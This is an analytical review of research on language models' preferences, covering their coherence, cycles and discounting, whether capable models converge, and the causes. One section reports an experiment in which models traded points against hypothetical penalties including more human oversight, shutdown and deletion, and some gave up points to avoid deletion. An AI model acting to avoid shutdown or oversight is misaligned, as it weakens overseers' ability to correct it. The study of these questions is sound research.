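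Huang, Diggans and colleagues compared three sizes of Meta's open Llama model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave each model a description of a traveller and a departure airport, and had it assign probabilities to 300 possible destinations. The table shows how many destinations each model gave any probability for a traveller leaving Indianapolis.

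| Llama model | Destinations in one answer | Destinations over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 29 | 100 |
| 70B | 19 | 32 |
| 405B | 30 | 54 |

The smallest model spread its choices most widely over repeated answers, as one would expect if preferences strengthen with size. But the largest model named more destinations than the middle one, which is fairly weak evidence against that trend. The count gives a destination with a tiny probability the same weight as the favourite, and the models were predicting a traveller's choices rather than making their own. The main 70B model, Llama 3.3, is also a later release than the 405B model, so different post-training could explain why its choices were more focused.

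Mazeika and colleagues report a single correlation between confidence and capability across all model families. They may already have the data for a better test, since their list includes seven Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Calculating the correlation within Qwen2.5 alone would hold the developer and model generation fixed, and probably much of the post-training too.

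## Whether preferences become more consistent with capability

A model's preferences are consistent, or coherent, to the extent that its choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues use the standard definition from decision theory, which requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if every pair of options is either ranked or tied. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out cycles. When both conditions hold, assigning each option one number, its utility, is enough to reproduce every choice.

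A language model's choices vary from trial to trial, so these conditions apply most naturally to the option it picks more often. Preferences can be strong and still be incoherent. Suppose a model always picks writing a program over summarising a contract, the contract over alphabetising a guest list, and the guest list over the program. If it would also pay a small fee to swap a task for one it prefers, somebody could repeat this cycle of swaps indefinitely and collect a fee each time. Wang and colleagues mention a related risk, the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

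Coherent preferences can also be weak. A second model might pick the program over the contract in 55% of trials, the contract over the guest list in 55%, and the program over the guest list in 60%. These preferences fit a single ranking, but each one is slight.

### Cycles and fitted utilities in stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell sharply as models became larger, to below 1% in the largest. The choices between the three pairs in a set can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets.

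The paper also reports log probabilities of cycles, −0.484 for a simulated random chooser and −1.61 for GPT-4o, but it is unclear how to convert these to percentages. The first figure would be 33% in base 10 or 62% in natural logarithms, but the expected value is 25%. The appendix cited for the method covers the study's limitations instead. Still, the figures show that cycles are much rarer in GPT-4o than in the random chooser.

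Cycles involve only three options at a time. A broader test is whether one set of utilities predicts a model's choices in general. Mazeika and colleagues took the pairs they had not used to fit the utilities and measured the share in which the model usually picked the outcome with the higher utility. This accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the random chooser. Across models, its correlation with MMLU scores was 0.76.

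High accuracy is good evidence of coherence because strong preferences alone would not produce it. A model that chose between each pair by coin flip and then always repeated that choice would have 100% confidence but only about 50% accuracy. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. If a model picks one option in 55% of trials, the other option will still win a majority of 20 answers about a quarter of the time, so a model with a perfectly coherent ranking could still have low accuracy. The results show that GPT-4o's choices come close to a single ranking, but they don't show that weaker models lack one.

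Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict utilities from the internal activity of three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy rose with model size, from near chance in the smaller models to almost that of the fitted utilities. This suggests that the larger models represent something like a utility internally. However, the rise in accuracy is not independent evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, because no probe could predict a small model's choices if they were mostly noise.

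### Why a coherent model can produce cycles

Wang and colleagues counted cycles differently, checking whether the model's three choices within each triple of questions formed a cycle. Their 20 groups of ten questions have 120 triples each, or 2,400 in total. The job tasks give 1,680 triples. The model chose only once from each pair, so a single unusual choice could create a cycle that taking the majority of 20 answers would have prevented.

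Position bias can also create cycles. If a model always picks the first option, the random order of each pair decides its choices among the program, the contract and the guest list. A cycle results if the program is listed before the contract, the contract before the guest list, and the guest list before the program. Reversing all three pairs also produces a cycle. These are two of eight equally likely arrangements, so a quarter of this model's triples are cycles.

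The next table shows how often the three hypothetical tasks would form a cycle if the model chose once from each pair. The model's true leads are still 200, 100 and 300 Elo points, and the position biases are averages from Wang and colleagues' study.

| Model | Position bias, Elo points | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| True leads | 0 | 15% |
| True leads, bias of an average reasoning model on questions | 94 | 16% |
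| True leads, bias of an average non-reasoning model on questions | 230 | 19% |
| True leads, bias of an average non-reasoning model on job tasks | 417 | 23% |
| Every lead doubled | 0 | 4% |
| No preferences | 0 | 25% |

In every row but the last, the model has the same perfectly coherent ranking, yet its cycle rate ranges from 4% to 23%. Doubling the leads has the largest effect. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models have stronger preferences, so cycles would become rarer with capability even if every model's underlying ranking were equally coherent.

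Their published data would allow a fairer test. A researcher could simulate each model's choices from its fitted scores and position bias, then count the cycles. Because the fitted scores form a single ranking, these cycles would come only from randomness and position bias. More cycles than this in the model's actual choices would suggest that its preferences are incoherent. If those extra cycles were rarer in more capable models, that would show that coherence rises with capability, separately from preference strength.

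### Cycles in revealed preferences

Wang and colleagues found that cycles on questions were rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67). Correlations with the other capability measures were similar, from −0.64 to −0.82. For job tasks, they were weaker, from −0.41 to −0.63.

The researchers then removed every model with a position bias of at least 200 Elo points. The intervals in this table were calculated the same way as those for preference strength.

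| Data | Models | r | Rank correlation | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.86 to −0.32 |
| Questions, strongly biased models removed | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Job tasks, strongly biased models removed | 13 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.70 to 0.35 |

The trend on questions weakens, and its rank correlation is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). The gap between −0.60 and −0.43 suggests that a few extreme models may account for much of the remaining trend. Llama 3.1 8B could be one of them, because it is the least capable model and its position bias on questions is small enough for it to remain in the analysis.

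Excluding seven models leaves very little of the trend on job tasks (p = 0.42). The remaining 13 models still score from 16 to 57 on the Intelligence Index, almost the full range, so a narrower range of capability does not explain the change. Five of the seven excluded models are among the eight least capable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak, strongly biased models could have inflated the job-task result.

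They nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative. In their view, the preferences are incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is a reasonable position for someone worried about exploitation, because whoever writes the prompt decides the order of the options and could use position bias to lead a model round a cycle.

It is less convincing as an answer to whether models' preferences become more coherent. A model that always picks the first option follows one rule perfectly, and its cycles appear only because the researchers shuffled the order. If they had always listed the tasks alphabetically, the same model would have had no cycles. If order effects express indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, the model's preferences may also be fully transitive. An agent can be indifferent among three tasks without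 contradiction, but a forced choice will still make it appear to prefer one in each pair.

Wang and colleagues also remove position bias when they calculate preference strength but leave it in when they count cycles. The filtered results are therefore more relevant to how preferences change with capability. They give moderate support for coherence rising with capability on questions and almost none on job tasks.

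A drawback of filtering is that it removes most of the models that answer without reasoning. All six models excluded from the question data answer this way, but only three of the remaining 14 do. Reasoning models have less position bias, which should make their cycles rarer whatever they prefer. In the hypothetical example, the difference in average bias between the two kinds of model changes the cycle rate only from 16% to 19% on questions, but from 16% to 23% on job tasks. Reasoning could therefore explain more of the trend on job tasks than on questions, which is consistent with filtering having a larger effect on job tasks.

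### Gambles and delayed rewards

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as an agent that maximises expected utility would. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. The gap between a model's utilities for gambles and these averages tended to be smaller the higher its MMLU score, with a correlation of −0.87. This is some of the best evidence that coherence increases with capability, because a model could rank guaranteed outcomes without any cycles and still fail the test.

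Their experiment on delayed rewards suggests the opposite. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and other sums 1 to 60 months later. An agent whose preferences stay consistent over time discounts exponentially, meaning each extra month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better. On that curve, the value of a sum delayed by t months is the sum divided by 1 + kt, where k is a constant. Across models, the hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.58), while the exponential curve's error was nearly uncorrelated with MMLU (0.09).

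Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. Suppose k is 0.1 per month, and the agent can have $1,000 now or $1,200 in three months. The later sum is worth $923 now (1,200 / 1.3), so the agent takes the $1,000. If both dates are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $455 (1,000 / 2.2) and the $1,200 is worth $480 (1,200 / 2.5), so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it faces the original choice and takes the $1,000.

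Mazeika and colleagues note that people also tend to discount hyperbolically, and they emphasise how much weight hyperbolic discounting gives to the distant future. They do not discuss the inconsistency it implies, and they did not test whether models reverse their choices when both dates move. They also left out models whose choices gave no consistent discount curve. The result still shows that capable models could become more consistent in one respect and less so in another.

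### Trade-offs between points and penalties

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models weigh a benefit against a cost in an orderly way. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. The prompt told it to maximise its points, but said that picking 3 would bring a penalty with an intensity from 0 to 10. The five penalties were reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. They ran each version 50 times at each intensity. None of the penalties or rewards was real.

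A model that weighs the three points against the penalty should take them while the penalty is mild and give them up once it is severe enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when the penalty was deletion, taking the points up to level 4 and refusing them from level 5. Claude Opus 4.1 took them only at level 0.

Across eight models and six versions, Mikaelson and colleagues found a meaningful, coherent trade-off in only five of the 48 combinations (10.4%). Another 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures. The table gives the number of versions in which each model showed any trade-off, including a weak one.

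| Developer | Versions with a trade-off, out of six |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0, GPT-4o 6, GPT-5 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 1, Claude Opus 4.1 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6 |

Trade-offs are generally more common in newer models, but GPT-5 is a clear exception. A model can have coherent preferences without making trade-offs. In several versions of the experiment, the Claude Opus models picked 3 at every intensity, consistently choosing points over avoiding the penalty, as instructed in the prompt.

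The 10.4% figure probably understates coherence for another reason, which is that the test did not allow for sampling error. To count as coherent, a model's willingness to take the points had to change in the same direction, or not at all, at every step from 0 to 10, and sampling error makes that hard to achieve. If a model's true rate of picking 3 falls from 55% to 50% between two levels, 50 trials at each level will show a rise instead about 30% of the time. GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions ranged over 90 percentage points, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed it as weak because the pattern was uneven.

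### Diagnosis under uncertainty

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their own beliefs and a single set of penalties for errors and deferrals. A model read a patient's details and estimated the probability of a disease. Separately, it read the same details and diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral best explained its decisions.

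Suppose the estimated losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.8 for deferring. If the model puts the probability of disease at 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.8 for deferring, so a consistent model should diagnose it. The table shows how often the models chose the option with the lowest expected loss across four medical problems. For the last two columns, the prompt also included a probability.

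| Model | Patient details only | With the model's own estimate | With the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Yamin and colleagues call this "substantial but imperfect" consistency, while Wang and colleagues describe the same results as moderate coherence. Unlike Wang and colleagues' data, the GPT-5 results allow a comparison within a single model. More reasoning made GPT-5's decisions less consistent when the prompt gave only the patient's details, but almost perfectly consistent when it included a probability. Evidently, reasoning doesn't make every kind of choice more coherent. Perhaps a model that reasons at length arrives at a somewhat different probability when deciding than when giving its estimate.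 Supplying the estimate would remove that difference.

These percentages can also be high simply because a model nearly always makes the same choice. Given only the patient's details, some models deferred almost every time, and a very low penalty for deferring explains those decisions almost perfectly. Adding a probability made the models more decisive and raised the estimated penalty. A model can therefore decide consistently within one prompt but apparently change its priorities between prompts. A ranking fitted to a single prompt, like the one for the Quora questions, cannot reveal this inconsistency.

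### Reports of happiness

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended the method of Mazeika and colleagues to conversations. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), they gave 56 models pairs of experiences and asked which one had made the model "more happy / less sad". Most of the experiences were transcripts presented as if the model had taken part in them, with conversations ranging from clerical work to users in distress.

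A single set of utilities fitted the models' paired choices reasonably well, and the fit improved with model scale. The models also rated each experience from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities, and the two measures agreed more closely in more capable models. The ratings are a useful check because a model could choose coherently between pairs of conversations and still give ratings that contradict those choices.

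Williams accepts that the answers are coherent, but argues that this is weak evidence of anything like pleasure or pain because other states could produce the same pattern. A model might have preferences without finding anything pleasant, or believe that one conversation was better than another. It might also be playing a character, as an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being hurt. Ren and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious. They describe their results as "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning states that affect behaviour the way pleasure and pain do. Williams replies that their tests do not distinguish these states from the alternatives.

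The same objection limits what the study can show about preferences. The models had not taken part in the conversations, so they may only have judged which transcript would make an assistant happier. A more capable model understands a transcript better and would make that judgement more consistently, just as it would rank cities by population more consistently. Its answers would be more coherent even if it had no preference between the conversations.

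Researchers could check this by asking the same models which conversation would have made a different assistant happier, and which one was longer. If coherence rose just as quickly with capability on those questions, the trend would mostly reflect better judgement. If it rose faster on questions about the models themselves, they might be developing something closer to a preference.

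## Whether more capable models agree more with one another

The rank correlations for questions and jobs support the claim that language models agree with each other. This is different from the claim that more capable models agree with each other more than weaker ones do, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. If the rankings of any two models correlated at 0.8 regardless of capability, there would be plenty of agreement but no convergence.

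They also fitted utilities to 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages for comparison. On a map that places similar sets of preferences close together, most of the language models sit in one small region. This is evidence that the models agree on politics, but it doesn't show whether the larger models sit closer together than the smaller ones.

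### The cosine-similarity test

To test for convergence, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities for the 500 outcomes as a vector, or list of 500 numbers. They compared every pair of models by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the utilities the two models assign to outcome i. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

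Suppose there were only three outcomes: a fall in poverty, a free kayak and an asteroid impact. One model gives them utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Multiplying the two models' utilities for each outcome and adding the results gives 1.5. Dividing this by the product of the vectors' lengths, √2 and √1.5, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.87. Doubling all of the second model's utilities would not change the similarity, so the measure does not reflect the overall strength of a model's preferences. When each model's utilities average zero, as they do here, cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation.

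The published comparison orders 21 models by MMLU score, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. Utilities were substantially more similar among the more capable models. Chance has little influence on a comparison of 500 outcomes, since unrelated utilities would usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09.

Mazeika and colleagues also grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score and measured how widely the five models' utilities for each outcome varied. This spread shrank as MMLU scores rose. However, the two measures are closely related. If every model's utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average variance within a group of five is

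0.8 × (1 − average correlation)

The spread must therefore shrink whenever the correlations within the group rise, so it is not a second, independent confirmation.

The five most capable models and the five least capable each include three Llamas and one Qwen, so having the same developer doesn't easily explain why the most capable models are more similar. But the three Llamas in the top group are closely related (versions 3.1 and 3.3), whereas those in the bottom group include both Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. This closer relationship could account for some of the extra similarity in the top group. Comparing only models from different companies would remove this effect.

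The test also used only stated preferences and models from 2024 or earlier. Some of the outcomes are ones almost anyone would agree on, such as less poverty. Models that understand the descriptions will agree about these, so part of the convergence may reflect better reading. Repeating the test with only outcomes that people disagree about would reduce this problem.

### How noise can look like disagreement

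The main deflationary explanation is that larger models have always shared the smaller models' preferences, and researchers simply measure them with less noise. Noisy measurements correlate weakly even when the quantities behind them match. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, published the formula for this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

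The reliability of a model's scores is the correlation between two independent measurements of them. The formula follows from treating each measured score as a true score plus an unrelated error. The errors don't change how the two models' scores vary together, but they spread out each model's scores. Because a correlation divides by that spread, the errors pull it toward zero.

This table applies the formula to models whose true preferences always correlate at 0.8.

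| Pair | Reliabilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.24 |
| A weak and a strong model | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Two strong models | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.72 |

The observed correlation triples from the first row to the last, even though no model's preferences have changed. This is a serious possibility in Mazeika and colleagues' study, because their fitted utilities predict larger models' choices more accurately.

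Still, random variation between answers is probably too small to explain their whole result. They collected about 179,000 answers from each model, so each outcome appeared in about 717 of them on average. By a rough calculation, if a model picked its preferred outcome in only 55% of trials, its scores would still have a reliability of about 0.85. The reliability would fall to 0.3 only if the model picked its preferred outcome just over 51% of the time. A strong position bias would make the scores less reliable than this calculation suggests.

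Noise is a bigger problem in Wang and colleagues' question experiment, where luck moves each question's score by about 100 Elo points. The reliability is 0.8 if a model's true scores have a standard deviation of 200 points (200² / (200² + 100²)), but only 0.2 if the standard deviation is 50. Stronger preferences would therefore make models appear to agree more about single questions, even if their true rankings stayed the same.

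Some errors do not average out. If a small model consistently favoured whichever outcome had the longer description, its scores would be highly repeatable but would still differ from those of a stronger model. A preference should survive rewording, so reliability should be measured by correlating scores from differently worded versions of the experiment. Mazeika and colleagues checked rewording in two of their more capable models, but checking the smallest ones would be more useful here.

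### Telling convergence from falling noise

The most direct test would measure every model at least twice, with different wording the second time, and divide each correlation between models by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂). If the corrected correlations were equally high for weak and strong models, lower noise in stronger models would explain the trend. If they still rose with capability, more capable models would have more similar preferences. Weak models would need more trials because the correction is unstable when reliability is very low.

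If a weak model's reliability stays very low even after many trials, the model may have hardly any preferences to compare. Stronger models might then develop the same preferences from almost nothing. This would be a real change, but calling it "convergence" would be slightly misleading, because the weak models would not have started with different preferences.

If noise is the only difference between models, a weak model should agree more with strong models than with other weak ones, as in the table. This is an easier test, because Mazeika and colleagues could run it on the similarities they have already calculated.

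Random sampling can hide agreement between models. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, WizardLM-2 was among the most unconventional models at the normal temperature, averaging 3.04 bits of surprisal. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, it averaged 0.94 bits and became the most conventional model, because its first choice was usually the same as the other models'. Phi-4 also became more conventional, but it still differed most from the others, at 3.32 bits.

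### Job tasks, news sources and human rights

In the job-task results, weak models tended to agree with each other, as did strong ones, and noise alone doesn't explain this. Wang and colleagues don't quantify the pattern or test whether agreement in general rises with capability. If two weak models agree as closely as two strong ones, and only mixed pairs disagree, then capability changes which preferences models share without changing how closely they agree.

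Reasoning could produce the same two groups, since it correlates with capability in that study. In Parikh's census, users can switch off reasoning in 25 models. With their usual settings, these models averaged 1.54 bits, meaning that their typical answer made up roughly 34% of other models' answers. Without reasoning, they averaged 2.10 bits, or roughly 23%. Reasoning can therefore make models answer more alike without any change in the underlying model, at least for single words.

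The clearest newer evidence for convergence comes from Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, But Who Do Agents Trust?*, a different group from the Khan and colleagues who offered GPT-4o a neutral option. They tested how 12 models choose between sources of information, including news outlets, scientific journals and online shops. In one experiment, each model read two versions of the same news story under the names of different outlets and picked the one with higher journalistic standards. The researchers ranked the outlets by how often each model picked them, then compared the models' rankings with Kendall's tau:

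τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

One set has 20 outlets, which form 190 pairs. If two models put 152 pairs in the same order and 38 in opposite orders, tau is 0.6.

Models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly. The smaller Llama and Qwen models had weaker preferences, which correlated weakly with those of all the other models. This is roughly what would happen if noise fell as models became more capable, but it would also happen if small models lacked preferences that larger ones share. In a separate experiment with real articles, the researchers found a similar contrast between smaller and larger models within the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, so differences between companies can't account for the whole pattern. The smaller models chose about equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, while most models favoured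 left-leaning and centrist ones.

Knowledge could account for much of the greater agreement among more capable models. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the outlet was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, apparently because the model didn't connect the handle with the organisation. A small model with little information about an outlet has no basis for ranking it, while a larger model can draw on the outlet's reputation. The prompt also asked about journalistic standards, so models may be agreeing about which outlets are reputable, much as they would agree about which cities are large.

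The results for little-known Amazon sellers support this interpretation. The models couldn't rely much on reputation there, so they had to weigh price, delivery time and customer ratings, and they weighed them quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price, while Mistral Nemo gave more to ratings. Source preferences also depend on training as well as size. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model had markedly different preferences from Meta's own assistant, although both started from the same base model. None of the 12 models was a frontier model, so the study mainly shows how small models differ from somewhat larger ones.

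In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models for their views on 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers translated them into seven other languages. GPT-4.1 also scored the responses from 1 (strongly reject the limit) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights.

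The models nonetheless differed greatly in how readily they accepted limits overall. In Zulu, average scores ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, although translation errors may have contributed to this gap. How closely two models appear to agree can also depend on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 by default, but almost 5 when the researchers told it to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

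The study includes several sizes of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. A proper test of convergence would correlate the models' scores across individual scenarios, then check whether those correlations rise with size. Comparing average endorsement by size would not test convergence. Suppose two small models average 1.5 and 3.5, while two large ones both average 2.5. The overall average is 2.5 at both sizes, but only the large models agree on the level of endorsement.

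### Frontier models in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's more recent *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses forced choices to rank well-known people, companies and countries. For example, a model must say which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing, or which of two countries it would rather see gain influence. The main comparison covers four frontier models with reasoning switched off: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The researchers ask about every pair in both orders and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the answers.

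According to Parikh, the dashboard shows that models rank the world almost identically. This is good evidence that frontier models from rival companies agree, but it can't show that agreement rises with capability, because all the models are strong. The choices may also reflect shared knowledge of reputations, as with the choices between news outlets. The researchers published the results, and the question about people has four versions. Comparing one model's rankings across those versions would show how reliable the rankings are, and so how much of the disagreement between models is noise.

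Companies can also move their models away from the consensus. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a tool from the nonprofit CivAI that puts the same questions to 20 models. One asks them to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. In the reporter's ten runs, nearly every model chose Gandhi, including Grok-3, but the newer Grok-4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always chose Elon Musk, whose company makes them. This is only one question, and an unusually easy one for a developer to influence.

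Parikh's census covers more releases, although it measures how similar models' answers are rather than their preferences. The table shows the correlation between surprisal and release order among models of a similar tier, such as flagships. A negative correlation means that newer models gave more conventional answers.

| Models | Correlation between release order and surprisal |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | −0.89 |
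| Qwen flagships | −0.70 |
| Grok | −0.60 |
| GPT | −0.47 |
| Claude flagships | +0.40 |

Models from four of the six companies became more conventional, but DeepSeek's showed no steady direction. Across all six companies, the correlation was −0.12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.42).

Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5 (1.00 bits). Several later models were less conventional, including Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), although Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed fairly conventional. Fable 5's difference from the other models is more than noise. It answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese and "mango" all eight times it was asked for a fruit, while the most common fruit among all the models was apple.

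## Why different models might share preferences

Models from rival companies tend to favour leisure questions and technical work, and to avoid recommendations and real estate. Falling measurement noise could explain why stronger models appear to agree more, but it can't explain why models agree at all, so their similar preferences must have another cause. They may have learned from the same text, received similar training as assistants, or taken on a similar character. They may also choose tasks they do well, or have picked up preferences from each other's outputs. These explanations are compatible, and different preferences could have different causes.

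### Overlapping pre-training data

Much pre-training text comes from the public web, so different companies' training data overlaps. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this overlap drives utility convergence. They reason by analogy that since models' descriptive representations (how they encode what things are like) tend to converge as models grow, their evaluative representations (how they encode what is better or worse) may converge too. They present this as a hypothesis and report no experiment that varies the pre-training data.

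The descriptive half of the analogy is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for an input. The numbers in one model's list have no fixed counterparts in another's, so researchers compare which inputs have similar lists in each model.

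You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, made this comparison for 204 pairs, each consisting of a language model and a vision model. The language model read 1,024 texts and the vision model saw the matching images. For each item, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same:

overlap = average over items of (shared neighbours / 10)

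Two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. After correcting for chance and for picking the best-matching layers of each model, the researchers found that overlap generally rose with model size. They also connected all the items within each model using the links with the shortest total length, and counted the links that both models shared. This measure of overall structure rose with size too.

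The results were weaker when the models also had to agree on distances. You and colleagues weighted each shared link by

w = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 39% of its unweighted value at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also faded. Larger models agree more about which things are alike, but much less clearly about exactly how alike they are.

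None of this involves preferences, and two models could organise tasks identically but value them differently. In this invented example, both models place three tasks at the same points on scales of open-endedness and risk. Model X adds a task's open-endedness to its score and subtracts its risk, while model Y subtracts both.

| Task | Open-endedness | Risk | Score in model X | Score in model Y |
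|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on fungi | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Converting temperatures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky medical question | 1 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

The two representations are identical, but X would choose the essay and Y the temperatures. Models can therefore converge in what they know about tasks without converging in which tasks they prefer. But the low agreement on exact distances is only a weak objection to Mazeika and colleagues, because two models can rank tasks in the same order without agreeing on them.

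*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence about values. A reward model scores answers during post-training, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. Reward models built from Meta's Llama favoured words about agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (closeness to others). The same difference appeared in the assistants used to build the reward models and in the pre-trained models behind those assistants. Pre-training can therefore affect values in ways that persist through later training. In this case, however, the effect was to make two model families differ, even though their training text presumably overlaps a good deal.

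A more basic problem is that the shared training text contains almost every taste. People who love fungi and people who love spreadsheets both wrote parts of it, and a model that predicts the text well has to imitate both. Pre-training can explain how models learned about these tastes, but it is less clear why it would make one of them the default.

### Similar post-training

Post-training could select for shared preferences. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that human or automated raters prefer. Companies generally want helpful and harmless assistants, so they may all reinforce similar preferences.

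This fits the models' preference for questions where an answer could help a lot and their avoidance of questions where an answer could do harm. The preference for leisure questions is harder to explain this way, because users seldom ask for reflections on memory or silence, and raters have no obvious reason to reward models for preferring them.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models' values through post-training. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen base models, which have had only pre-training, and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and often substantially. After a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about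 immigration was 38 percentage points higher, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

Preference optimisation usually changed the model's values less, though one common method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues plausibly attribute the smaller changes to standard datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values and so give the model little signal to favour one set over another. When they built a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers did differ in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's values too.

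Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the training data more tightly. They selected survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained base models from three developers on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, in steps of ten points. Their agreement score is

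agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count how often the model gives each group's majority answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 80 questions and the Republican answer to 20, its agreement with Democrats is 0.8. If Democratic answers made up 70% of its training examples, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

All three models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training covered. Their answers also shifted in the same direction, though by less, on questions it did not cover. This supports the post-training explanation, because models from different developers can develop similar leanings after training on the same data. It also shows how a slight imbalance in companies' data could turn into a firm preference. However, the amplification occurred when the models answered directly, and their answers stayed close to the mixture in the data when they reasoned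 first.

Early training can also be hard to undo. In one Llama model, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed an existing leaning, but a common form of preference optimisation left most of it in place. Preference optimisation removed a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers in the data opposed it. If companies start with similar example answers, their models could therefore keep similar preferences even when the later stages differ.

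Developers can also change preferences on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

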